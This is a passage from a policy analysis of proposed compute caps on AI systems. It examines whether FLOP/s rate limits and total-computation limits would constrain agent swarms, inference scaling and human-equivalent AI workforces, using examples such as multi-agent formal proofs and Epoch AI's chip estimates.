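Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. With 10,000 times the normal inference, it performs as if it had been trained with about 6×10^26 FLOP, an increase of 2.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ord rounds this to 10^27, which is Aguirre's limit on total computation. The result depends heavily on the exchange rate between inference and training. Ord cites earlier research in which a tenfold increase in inference was often equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude more training. At those rates, the same model would match one trained with anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

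A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would not prevent this substitution. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 10^24 FLOP is roughly enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times as much inference means 10 million tokens, or 2×10^18 FLOP, not counting attention. A system running at the cap could produce 50 such answers per second, or 500,000 ordinary ones, so the cap would limit how widely an operator could use the improved performance. Similarly, Ord points out that with limited hardware, a developer who needs 100 times as much inference per task can at first use a new model on only 1% as many tasks.

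Aguirre's limit on total computation does not solve the problem either, even when worded to include inference. Adding 2×10^18 FLOP of inference to 10^24 FLOP of training barely changes the total, but under Ord's rule the extra inference has a large effect on capability. A threshold that captured this effect would have to consider how someone uses a model as well as how its developer trained it. Ord thinks such a rule would be more difficult because it would regulate dangerous uses, whereas existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects.

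Ord's main reservation is that many methods eventually stop helping. He doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference, though he expected better methods to raise these limits. AISI's later results support both points. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones. In the simulated corporate attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to reach its limit, while most newer models kept improving with more tokens. A weak model is therefore a poor candidate for Ord's substitution. But a model can fall below a training threshold without being weak, especially if its developer uses recent methods. Ord's estimate seems plausible for work that a computer can check but doubtful for tasks like those in HealthBench.

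### Dividing a task among agents

In a typical team, a lead agent splits a task into parts, other agents work on the parts at the same time, and the lead combines the results. Each agent can use its whole context for its own part. But it gets information about the other parts only through messages from other agents, which use tokens, and one agent's mistake can spread to others.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, type of team and benchmark, using the same instructions and tools throughout. Teams and single agents had the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent.

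On financial analysis, a team with a lead agent scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. One agent could read regulatory filings while others searched elsewhere. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8%, while the different kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To build a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall, and each step depends on the one before it. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents and spent much of its budget on messages between them.

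The type of team also affected how errors spread. Coordination failures multiplied wasted work by 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with 4.4 when a lead agent checked them. These failures had a much smaller effect on final results, with failure rates typically 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the researchers' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, two of the six benchmarks used 20 tasks for each combination, and the AI models tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

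More recent work also finds that small teams are the most efficient on some tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent when building web applications. Larger teams used more tokens, both per agent and in total. This result measures efficiency and doesn't show whether a larger team could finish a project that a smaller one couldn't.

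Much larger teams have succeeded on tasks that have clear parts and can be checked automatically. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini used 16 agents at Anthropic to write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system, a demanding test.

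#### The two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

The clearest example of work by a large team of agents is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians had long wanted a version in which a computer could check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete version in September, in 11 days. It contained 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents did the work with direction from a researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof and how each depended on the others.

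*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents repeated the work without the platform or the researcher. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as before, and used a third as many output tokens. The team had at least ten times as many agents as the first team but wrote tokens only about three times as fast. The rest of the speedup came from needing fewer tokens.

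The agents in the November run used a newer model and had a better starting point. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, one sentence on the route to take, and 47 lemmas (smaller results that support a larger proof) from the September work. How much of the improvement came from adding agents therefore cannot be determined from the comparison.

A mathematical proof is also unusually easy to divide among agents. An agent can use a lemma without reading its proof, and Lean rejects mistakes before other agents build on them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes more generally that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

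### The debate over agent swarms

Some forecasts of runaway progress to superintelligence assume that millions of AI agents could do AI research in parallel, with each advance producing better agents for the next round. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these forecasts greatly overestimate what additional agents contribute. He writes that more agents can solve many problems sooner but do much less to help AI solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as the number of agents grows and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

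Naam also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew by a factor of 124, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew by a factor of only 1.6. This gap may be due more to the experiments than to the agents, since AI experiments need their own computing time, which extra agents do not supply. But a shortage of computing time would slow runaway AI research just as much as poor teamwork among agents would.

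Naam's argument fits the evidence from Kim and colleagues on sequential tasks, and from McFadyen and colleagues on repeated attempts by newer models. It is weakest at the largest scales, because he extends curves from experiments with about 100 agents to a billion. He acknowledges that the data are limited and that the returns may change. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, questions how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving, with or without swarms. Better models can also make larger teams useful, as the November Fermat run suggests.

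The best counterexample is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. Unlike the Fermat project, this was new mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours.

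The result shows that a swarm can take part in a major discovery, but not how much the swarm contributed and how much the model did. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), OpenAI used an unreleased model that the company considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Two mathematicians have also asked whether drafts they had entered into OpenAI's coding tool influenced the proof.

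Even if Naam is right about intelligence, his argument does not address Aguirre's concern about oversight. Naam accepts that swarms work faster, and people may be unable to follow a large body of work that agents finish in a day, even if each piece is ordinary.

### How the largest runs compare with the cap

Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose the size of their models, so estimating the FLOP/s of these runs requires assuming a size. A generous assumption is a trillion active parameters, or 2×10^12 FLOP per token. Long contexts can add a lot of attention computation, so the upper figures below allow ten times as many operations to cover attention and the processing of input.

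| Run | Output tokens per second | Estimated achieved rate (FLOP/s) | Share of a 10^20 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September (about 6 billion tokens in 11 days) | 6,300 | 1.3×10^16 to 1.3×10^17 | about 1/8,000 to 1/800 |
| Fermat, November (about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours) | 19,000 | 4×10^16 to 4×10^17 | about 1/2,600 to 1/260 |
| Navier–Stokes (10,000 agents, assuming 50 tokens per second each) | 500,000 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 1/100 to 1/10 |

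Both Fermat runs were far below the cap. The Navier–Stokes run was probably at between a hundredth and a tenth of the cap, but this estimate is less certain because the run's token count is assumed.

ClawBeat reports that OpenAI put the cost of computation for the Navier–Stokes run in the millions of dollars, which allows a rough check of the estimate in the table. At an assumed price of $2.50 per hour for an H100, $5 million would rent about 23,000 of them for 88 hours. Their combined peak rate would be about 2.3×10^19 FLOP/s, and at 10% utilization they would achieve 2.3×10^18, which agrees with the table. If the cap applied to peak rate, the run could have taken up nearly a quarter of it.

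At 50 tokens per second, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the achieved rate would allow about a million agents of this size in short contexts, or 100,000 with the allowance for long ones. The cap would restrict only swarms at least 10 to 100 times as large as the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A much lower cap would mainly have slowed OpenAI down. At a tenth of the run's rate, the same work would have taken about 37 days. Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would probably have covered the Navier–Stokes run, but it would have missed both Fermat runs.

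## Converting operations per second into human-equivalent workers

Writers on AI convert computing power into human workers in two ways. The brain method divides the available operations per second by an estimate of the number needed to match one human brain. The session method uses data from real models to calculate how many agents a set of chips can run at once, then converts their running hours into working weeks. For a system at 10^20 FLOP/s, the brain method gives about 100,000 people. The session method gives from 170,000 to almost 100 million full-time workers, depending on the model and on whether the cap applies to the peak or the achieved rate.

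### The brain method

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith used four kinds of evidence to estimate how much computation it takes to match the brain. His mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to imitate the signaling between neurons. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses every second, and he allowed 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already imitate (such as the retina), derived an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and considered how much information the brain's parts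 exchange. He put the probability that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows the equivalent of 100,000 brains. The mechanistic range gives between 1,000 and 10 million. If the figure is 10^21 FLOP/s per brain, a system at the cap would have a tenth of the computation of one brain.

Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match a person's performance with the right software, which may be very hard to write. He does not claim that any existing program performs as well as a person at that rate, or that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. His figure is also not a minimum, since a pocket calculator beats people at arithmetic with far less computation, and a language model may need much less than a brain for some kinds of office work. A system at the cap could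 therefore do either more or less than the figure of 100,000 brains suggests.

### The session method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated how many agents the world's new AI chips could run (summarized in Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Production of AI chips depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, so Epoch used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300s, a successor to NVIDIA's B200, manufacturers could build. It then multiplied that total by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

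Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on leading models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 alone. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, and those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Li and Bye caution that delays in building data centers could leave some of the chips temporarily unused.

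Applying this to one system at the cap requires knowing how many agents each chip can serve. In June, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). A GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro served 57.5 agents, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If Epoch assumed a similar number, its 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million GB300s, and its range for leading models equals one to five agents per chip.

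The cap is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, based on Aguirre's rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100, which is its speed on 16-bit numbers. A GB300 performs 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), so 40,000 GB300s would reach the cap. If a regulator counted 8-bit operations instead, the cap would allow half as many chips, and the peak-rate figures below would halve.

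| What the cap would allow | FLOP/s for each | Number | Full-time workers, by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains, at Carlsmith's 10^15 | 10^15 | 100,000 | 420,000 |
| Agents on leading models, cap on peak rate | 5×10^14 to 2.5×10^15 | 40,000 to 210,000 | 170,000 to 870,000 |
| Agents on leading models, cap on achieved rate | 5×10^13 to 2.5×10^14 | 400,000 to 2.1 million | 1.7 to 8.7 million |
| Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, cap on peak rate | 4×10^13 | 2.3 million | 9.7 million |
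| Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, cap on achieved rate | 4×10^12 | 23 million | 97 million |

The rows for achieved rate assume 10% utilization, which lets the operator use ten times as many chips. The last column assumes that brains and agents both work around the clock.

Epoch's entire projected supply of chips would be enough for about 800 systems, each with a peak rate at the cap. The cap would limit the workforce inside each system, but together the 800 systems could still supply more hours of work than everyone employed in the United States.

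### Why the methods disagree

The two methods' results can differ by a factor of 100 or more because a language model performs far fewer operations per second than Carlsmith estimates a brain does. A cap on achieved rate that allows the equivalent of 100,000 brains would allow 10 million copies of the 100-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens per second. Carlsmith's estimate also covers everything the brain does, including seeing, moving the body and learning from each experience, and a model that edits spreadsheets does little of this.

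The gap almost disappears for leading models under a cap on peak rate. An agent running one of these models occupies between a fifth of a GB300 and a whole one, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Each agent therefore takes up roughly 10^15 FLOP/s of theoretical capacity, the same as Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. This is a coincidence, because Carlsmith's estimate is based on synapses, while the number of agents per chip depends on memory and software. When either improves, that number can rise much faster than the chip's FLOP/s.

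Some published comparisons widen the gap between the two methods by adjusting for working hours in only one of them. In 2025, three researchers at Epoch compared OpenAI's output over 24 hours with a person's output in an eight-hour day, but made no such adjustment in their brain-based estimate. The same adjustment would have tripled that estimate.

### Earlier estimates and what happened next

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models. At realistic utilization, these performed around 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s, which is close to the limit Aguirre's cap would set. The paper combined its compute estimate with usage figures to estimate that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day.

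Denain and colleagues then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens equal the daily thinking of 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. They combined the two methods into an estimate with a median of 7 million workers and a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Scaling the median down slightly to match the cap gives about 6 million workers, which is within the range for leading models under a cap on achieved rate.

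They also applied the brain method, which gave about 100,000 workers. They described this as around 500 times smaller, but their figures imply a difference of about 70 times.

OpenAI has since acquired more hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from May 2026, estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.1 million that Denain and colleagues assumed. If OpenAI still used the same model and the same share of its chips for inference, their method would give about 11 million workers. But OpenAI has replaced both its models and many of its chips, so this figure is only a rough guide.

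Forecasters made similar calculations for systems that did not yet exist. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its accompanying *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed.

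OpenAI's Ultrafast mode reached the forecast speed early. It can already exceed fifty times human speed, which is 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. But the largest team OpenAI is known to have used on a single problem, the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, was a hundredth of the forecast size. The forecast dates were also less firm than many readers assumed. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

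The forecast is a useful test of the cap because it describes the kind of runaway Aguirre wants to prevent. A million copies at 670 tokens per second would use about 1.3×10^20 FLOP/s if the model had 100 billion active parameters. One system that complied with a cap on achieved rate could then run three quarters of the scenario's research workforce. If the model had a trillion active parameters, the cap would allow about 75,000 copies. Whether the cap would stop this scenario therefore depends on how large a superintelligent model would be, which nobody knows.

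### From hours to output

Li and Bye count only working hours. The amount of work done also depends on how fast agents work, how often they succeed and how much supervision they need. The table starts with 100,000 agents on a leading model, near the middle of the range for a cap on peak rate. From the third row on, each row changes one assumption and keeps the agents running nonstop.

| Assumption | Full-time workers |
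|---|---|
| Agents run 40 hours a week | 100,000 |
| Agents run 168 hours a week, at a person's speed | 420,000 |
| Agents work at 0.18 times a person's speed | 76,000 |
| Agents work at 1.8 times a person's speed | 760,000 |
| Agents work at 10 times a person's speed | 4.2 million |
| Agents work at 100 times a person's speed | 42 million |
| 72.7% of the agents' work is usable | 310,000 |
| One person supervises every two agents at all hours | 210,000, after subtracting the supervisors |

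#### Speed

Speed has the largest effect and is the hardest factor to estimate. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that agents write code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people. The METR figures suggest a much lower speed. At 50 tokens per second, a model needs 33 minutes to write 100,000 tokens and more than five and a half hours to write a million, so GPT-5 would have done an hour of human work at 0.18 to 1.8 times a person's speed. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task.

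Agents are often slower than people when clicking through ordinary software. 01.me cites research in which agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people, and later steps took up to three times as long as early ones.

In Ultrafast mode, at 750 tokens per second, GPT-5 would have finished an hour of human work in 2 to 22 minutes, but the chips that could run 100,000 copies at normal speed could not have run that many at this rate. Multiplying the number of copies at normal speed by the speed of a fast mode therefore overstates how much work the chips can do.

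#### Success

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent that 01.me describes, completed 72.7% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and people completed 72.4%. On this benchmark, the estimate of 420,000 workers therefore needs no discount for failed tasks. Counting the agent's failed tasks as worthless, without doing the same for people, would lower the estimate to about 310,000.

Other kinds of work need a large model. In November 2026 Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. If a model cannot do a job at all, running more copies does not help, and they amount to zero worker equivalents for that job. For this reason, Denain and colleagues limit their estimate to tasks that AI can already perform.

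A failure also does more damage when nobody notices it. An agent that puts a wrong figure in a financial report may create work for everyone who relies on it. Simply multiplying by the success rate leaves out this damage.

#### Supervision

Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of Claude Code users run only one or two agents at once. If 100,000 agents needed one supervisor for every two, running them around the clock would take 210,000 full-time supervisors. If the agents stopped whenever their supervisors went home, they would supply the hours of 100,000 workers but need 50,000 supervisors, a net gain of 50,000 workers. The factor of 4.2 for nonstop operation depends on agents being able to work overnight without supervision.

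Jellyfish Research measured users' habits with one tool, so its figure is weak evidence of how many agents a person could oversee. Martin's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used 1,000 agents with no researcher directing them, on a task where software could check every step. Less supervision raises the number of workers, but it also strengthens Aguirre's concern that people will be unable to follow what the system does.

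#### Copies and people

A workforce of 420,000 people includes nurses, electricians, lawyers and managers, who know different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so adding copies adds less variety of skill than hiring people does. The copies also have to divide the work, and Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, which Epoch AI lists in *Economic impact of AI*, that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can split up a problem and recombine the results.

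Copies also have advantages that a head count leaves out. A company can start thousands of them in minutes, and Denain and colleagues point out that if copies could learn from their work and share the results, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. So 100,000 agents might be worth more than as many employees on a task with many independent parts, and much less on a task that requires judgment from several professions.

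Li and Bye assume that agents run continuously, but they warn that the supply of agents may outgrow the work available for them. Idle agents produce nothing but still count toward the number that a chip can run.

### A cap in worker equivalents

A government worried about the size of an AI workforce could try to limit it directly, for example to 10,000 full-time workers per system. Unlike a limit in FLOP/s, this rule would keep its meaning as chips and models changed. Using hours alone, 10,000 workers correspond to about 2.4×10^18 FLOP/s by the brain method, 1×10^18 to 6×10^18 for agents on leading models under a peak-rate count, and 10^17 for agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. To keep all of these below 10,000 workers, a fixed FLOP/s limit would have to be a thousand times lower than Aguirre's.

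A legal definition of a worker equivalent that included speed and success would be very hard to apply. The government would have to choose a set of tasks, measure how people perform on them, and test every new model. A company could contest the choice of tasks, and the evidence would rarely settle the dispute, since the upper end of Denain and colleagues' confidence interval is 750 times the lower end. A model update could also suddenly put a system over the limit with no change in its hardware. Some regulators might welcome a rule that became stricter as models improved, but operators would find it hard to plan.

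A limit on the number of agents running at once would be easier to apply. Running nonstop, about 2,400 agents would work as many hours as 10,000 full-time workers. Artificial Analysis' benchmark already measures how many agents a system can serve, and a regulator could adapt it to rate data centers. The rule would have to specify how fast each agent runs, because a system can serve more agents at lower speeds. Forkast reports that the benchmark's tiers range from 20 to 180 tokens per second for each agent, and that GB300s served about 91,500 agents per megawatt at the slowest tier. Wccftech reports 61,400 per megawatt, probably at a faster tier.

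The regulator would also have to run the test on each company's own models. According to Epoch, the same chips can run between 11 and 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on leading models, so a rating based on one public model could be badly wrong for another. Even an accurate rating of how many agents a system can run would not measure how much those agents can accomplish.

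## Why a limit on rate does not limit total work

The amount of computation a system performs is its rate multiplied by the time it runs. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a system performs 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days and 3.2×10^27 in a year. A rate cap does not limit how long a system runs, so an operator willing to wait can finish a job of any size under it.

If the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations ran at a combined 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s for 88 hours, they performed between 3×10^23 and 3×10^24 FLOP. A system at the cap could match that in 53 minutes to 9 hours, and in a year it could perform 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Even a system held to 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the cap, would perform 10 to 100 times as much in a year as the agents did.

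The cap also applies to each system separately. Ten operators, each running one system at the cap, together perform 10^27 FLOP every 11.6 days. Epoch AI's projected supply of chips would be enough for about 800 such systems. Together, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in three and a half hours at their peak rate, or in about a day and a half at 10% utilization.

### Aguirre's limit on total computation

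Aguirre tries to close this gap with his limit of 10^27 FLOP on total computation. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human define output compute as all computation that could have changed a given AI output, including the training of every neural network involved. Training therefore uses up part of the allowance before the system starts running. A model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP has 10^26 FLOP left, which lasts less than 12 days at the full permitted rate.

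| Training computation | FLOP left for running | Time at 10^20 FLOP/s | Time at 10^19 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9.9×10^26 | 115 days | 3.1 years |
| 10^26 | 9×10^26 | 104 days | 2.9 years |
| 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 9×10^26 | 10^26 | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| 9.9×10^26 | 10^25 | 28 hours | 11.6 days |

These times assume the wording of Aguirre's policy chapter, since his table of risk tiers limits training alone.

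As Ord's rule of thumb implies, the sum of training and inference compute is a poor guide to capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) instead proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms, so every tenfold increase in inference adds the same amount to the score. But a limit on this score would be worse at stopping a long run than a limit on the plain sum, because each day of running adds less to the score than the day before.

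Aguirre's total grows only when one result feeds into the next, so it does not combine the computation from separate conversations. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that OpenAI processes 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8×10^14 FLOP each. That comes to about 7×10^26 FLOP a year, or an average of 2.3×10^19 FLOP/s. But the total for any one answer is little more than the computation used to train the model. OpenAI could run such a service for decades without the total for any answer reaching 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's two caps therefore limit how fast a system works and how long a chain of AI results can grow, but not how much work a company's AI does overall.

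An operator can't evade a limit on total computation by splitting a long job among several systems and then combining the results. Suppose ten systems use the same model, trained with 9×10^26 FLOP, and each performs another 10^26 FLOP. Each system alone accounts for 10^27 FLOP in total, just within the limit. A report that draws on all ten takes 1.9×10^27 FLOP to produce, even if the shared training counts only once, and so exceeds the limit.

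### The human-input cutoff

Under Aguirre's definition, an auditor would trace an output back through every earlier AI output that contributed to it, stopping "where a human has provided a significant change to the input". Without some cutoff, the total would eventually include a large part of all computing ever done. But Aguirre does not define "significant".

A scientist who reads an AI system's results and writes a new research question has probably made a significant change, but a manager who types "continue" probably has not. An editor who rewrites two paragraphs of a forty-page plan is harder to classify, as is a researcher who chooses one of ten proposed experiments without changing it. Aguirre does address one kind of choice, in which developers train several models and use human judgment to discard some of them. The total for a model they keep excludes the discarded models but still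 includes all of its own computation.

If the standard for a qualifying change were loose, the cutoff would do little to limit total computation. Each change would reset the count of computation performed while running to zero, although the training would still count. The model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP could run at the full rate all year if a person made a qualifying change every 11 days, or about 33 times a year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need only three or four changes a year.

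A strict standard creates the opposite problem. By the end of those 11.6 days, a system may have built up notes, program files and databases. Aguirre wants auditors to assume that an earlier computation influenced a later one unless they have clear reason to think otherwise. If someone changed one page of instructions, the old computation could still affect the output through every other file. Nobody could rework all that material. A 100-billion-parameter model can process 5×10^14 tokens with 10^26 FLOP, and a person who read 240,000 tokens a day would need about two billion days to read them.

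A more practical rule might restart the count only when the operator erases the system's working memory and saved files, and a person writes the new instructions. That person would have to understand the work well enough to explain how to continue it. Operators would probably resist the rule because they would have to erase files that are much of what they paid for.

### Work that outlasts a run

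AI systems leave behind results, software and training data that later systems can use. Anthropic's November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, started with 47 lemmas from the September project. Under Aguirre's definition, the total computation for the November proof would include the roughly 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP used in September, unless the staff's choice of lemmas counted as a significant human change.

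Saved results also cause a problem for Aguirre's definition of the rate, which counts the change in output compute from one output to the next. Suppose an assistant opens OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and answers a question about it a minute later. Read literally, the definition counts all the computation behind the proof as part of that minute, which gives a rate 50 to 500 times the cap. Aguirre probably means to include only new computation, since he also describes the rate as the compute used to produce the next output. In that case, a system can reuse saved work with almost no increase in its rate, and only the total includes the earlier computation.

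Aguirre's caps apply to AI outputs, so neither covers what a program written by AI agents does on its own. Such a program, like Carlini's compiler, can run for years on ordinary processors without any AI. The computation used to write it counts again only if an AI system later relies on the program's results.

#### Training later models on AI outputs

A developer can also use a model's outputs to train its successor. Ord describes a cycle in which a model reasons at length about many problems, and the developer trains a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning. The new model then reasons at length, and the cycle repeats.

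DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way, starting from random play. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, searching possible moves to improve on the network's initial evaluation of each position. It then trained on the results. After 40 days of training, it reached a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because a single pass through the network could now supply much of what it had learned through search.

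Ord does not know whether repeating this cycle would work as well for language models. If it did, a rate cap would slow each round, but the final model could run on very little of the permitted rate.

Aguirre's total would cover this process in principle. It includes the computation used to prepare training data and, for a distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger model), the computation used to train the larger model. Each generation's total would therefore include the computation behind the previous one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are narrower. They explain what developers must include when they compare a model with the AI Act's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

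| Computation | Aguirre's total | European Commission's total |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data with AI | Included | Included, even for discarded samples |
| Generating training data that is publicly available | Included | Excluded |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Included | Excluded |
| Trial models that people discard | Excluded | Excluded if they contribute only lessons learned by people |
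| Running the finished model | Included | Excluded |

The European Commission excludes public AI-generated data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Aguirre's method has the same problem. A company with good records could trace results within its own data centers, but it could not determine how much computation went into an anonymous article or program found online.

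The Commission also allows estimates of training computation to be off by 30%. For a model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP, the allowed error is 2.7×10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the amount left for running it under Aguirre's limit. A combined limit on training and inference would require much more accurate records than the European rule does.

### Budgets per period

A government could instead give each company a fixed budget of operations per month or year. The budget could cover everything the company runs, across separate conversations and systems, whether or not a person had edited the input. Auditors would still need to measure computation accurately, but they would not have to trace the history of each output.

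A company could still use its annual budget in a short burst. A budget of 3.2×10^27 FLOP would last all year at 10^20 FLOP/s but less than four days at 10^22 FLOP/s, so a government that also wanted to limit speed would need a rate cap.

Bornstein and Bedi propose annual inference allowances that companies could trade or save for later years. Their aims are to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, and they measure the allowances in units of power. A company that performed more operations per watt could therefore do more computation with the same allowance. Their formulas for a company's annual use of computation are:

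without trading: (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

with trading: (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

Here a is the cost of an operation, b is the price at which a company can buy or sell the right to perform one, and k describes how quickly more computation improves performance. If k is 1 and a equals b, trading reduces use by 29%. The size of the allowance does not appear in either formula because a company in this model can always buy more at the same price. A safety budget would need a firm upper limit, and it should not let companies save allowances, since a company could use several years of saved allowances on one very fast run.

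#### How much research would fit under a cap

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimates how much AI research would still have been possible under a FLOP cap or a hardware cap. A FLOP cap limits total operations, for example to 10^21 a month, while a hardware cap limits the combined speed of a developer's chips. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach that monthly limit in ten seconds.

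Barnett collected 36 improvements to pre-training that developers used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments on the transformer, the design behind most language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Testing ZeRO, a method for dividing training among many chips, took negligible computation but used hardware capable of 5×10^16 FLOP/s.

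A FLOP cap equal to the training computation of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would still have allowed about half of these innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s.

Aguirre's limits are far higher. The largest amount of computation in Barnett's data is 3.85×10^23 FLOP, for a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. A system running at Aguirre's rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s could perform that many operations in 64 minutes. The fastest hardware in the data ran at 4.8×10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/200 of the cap.

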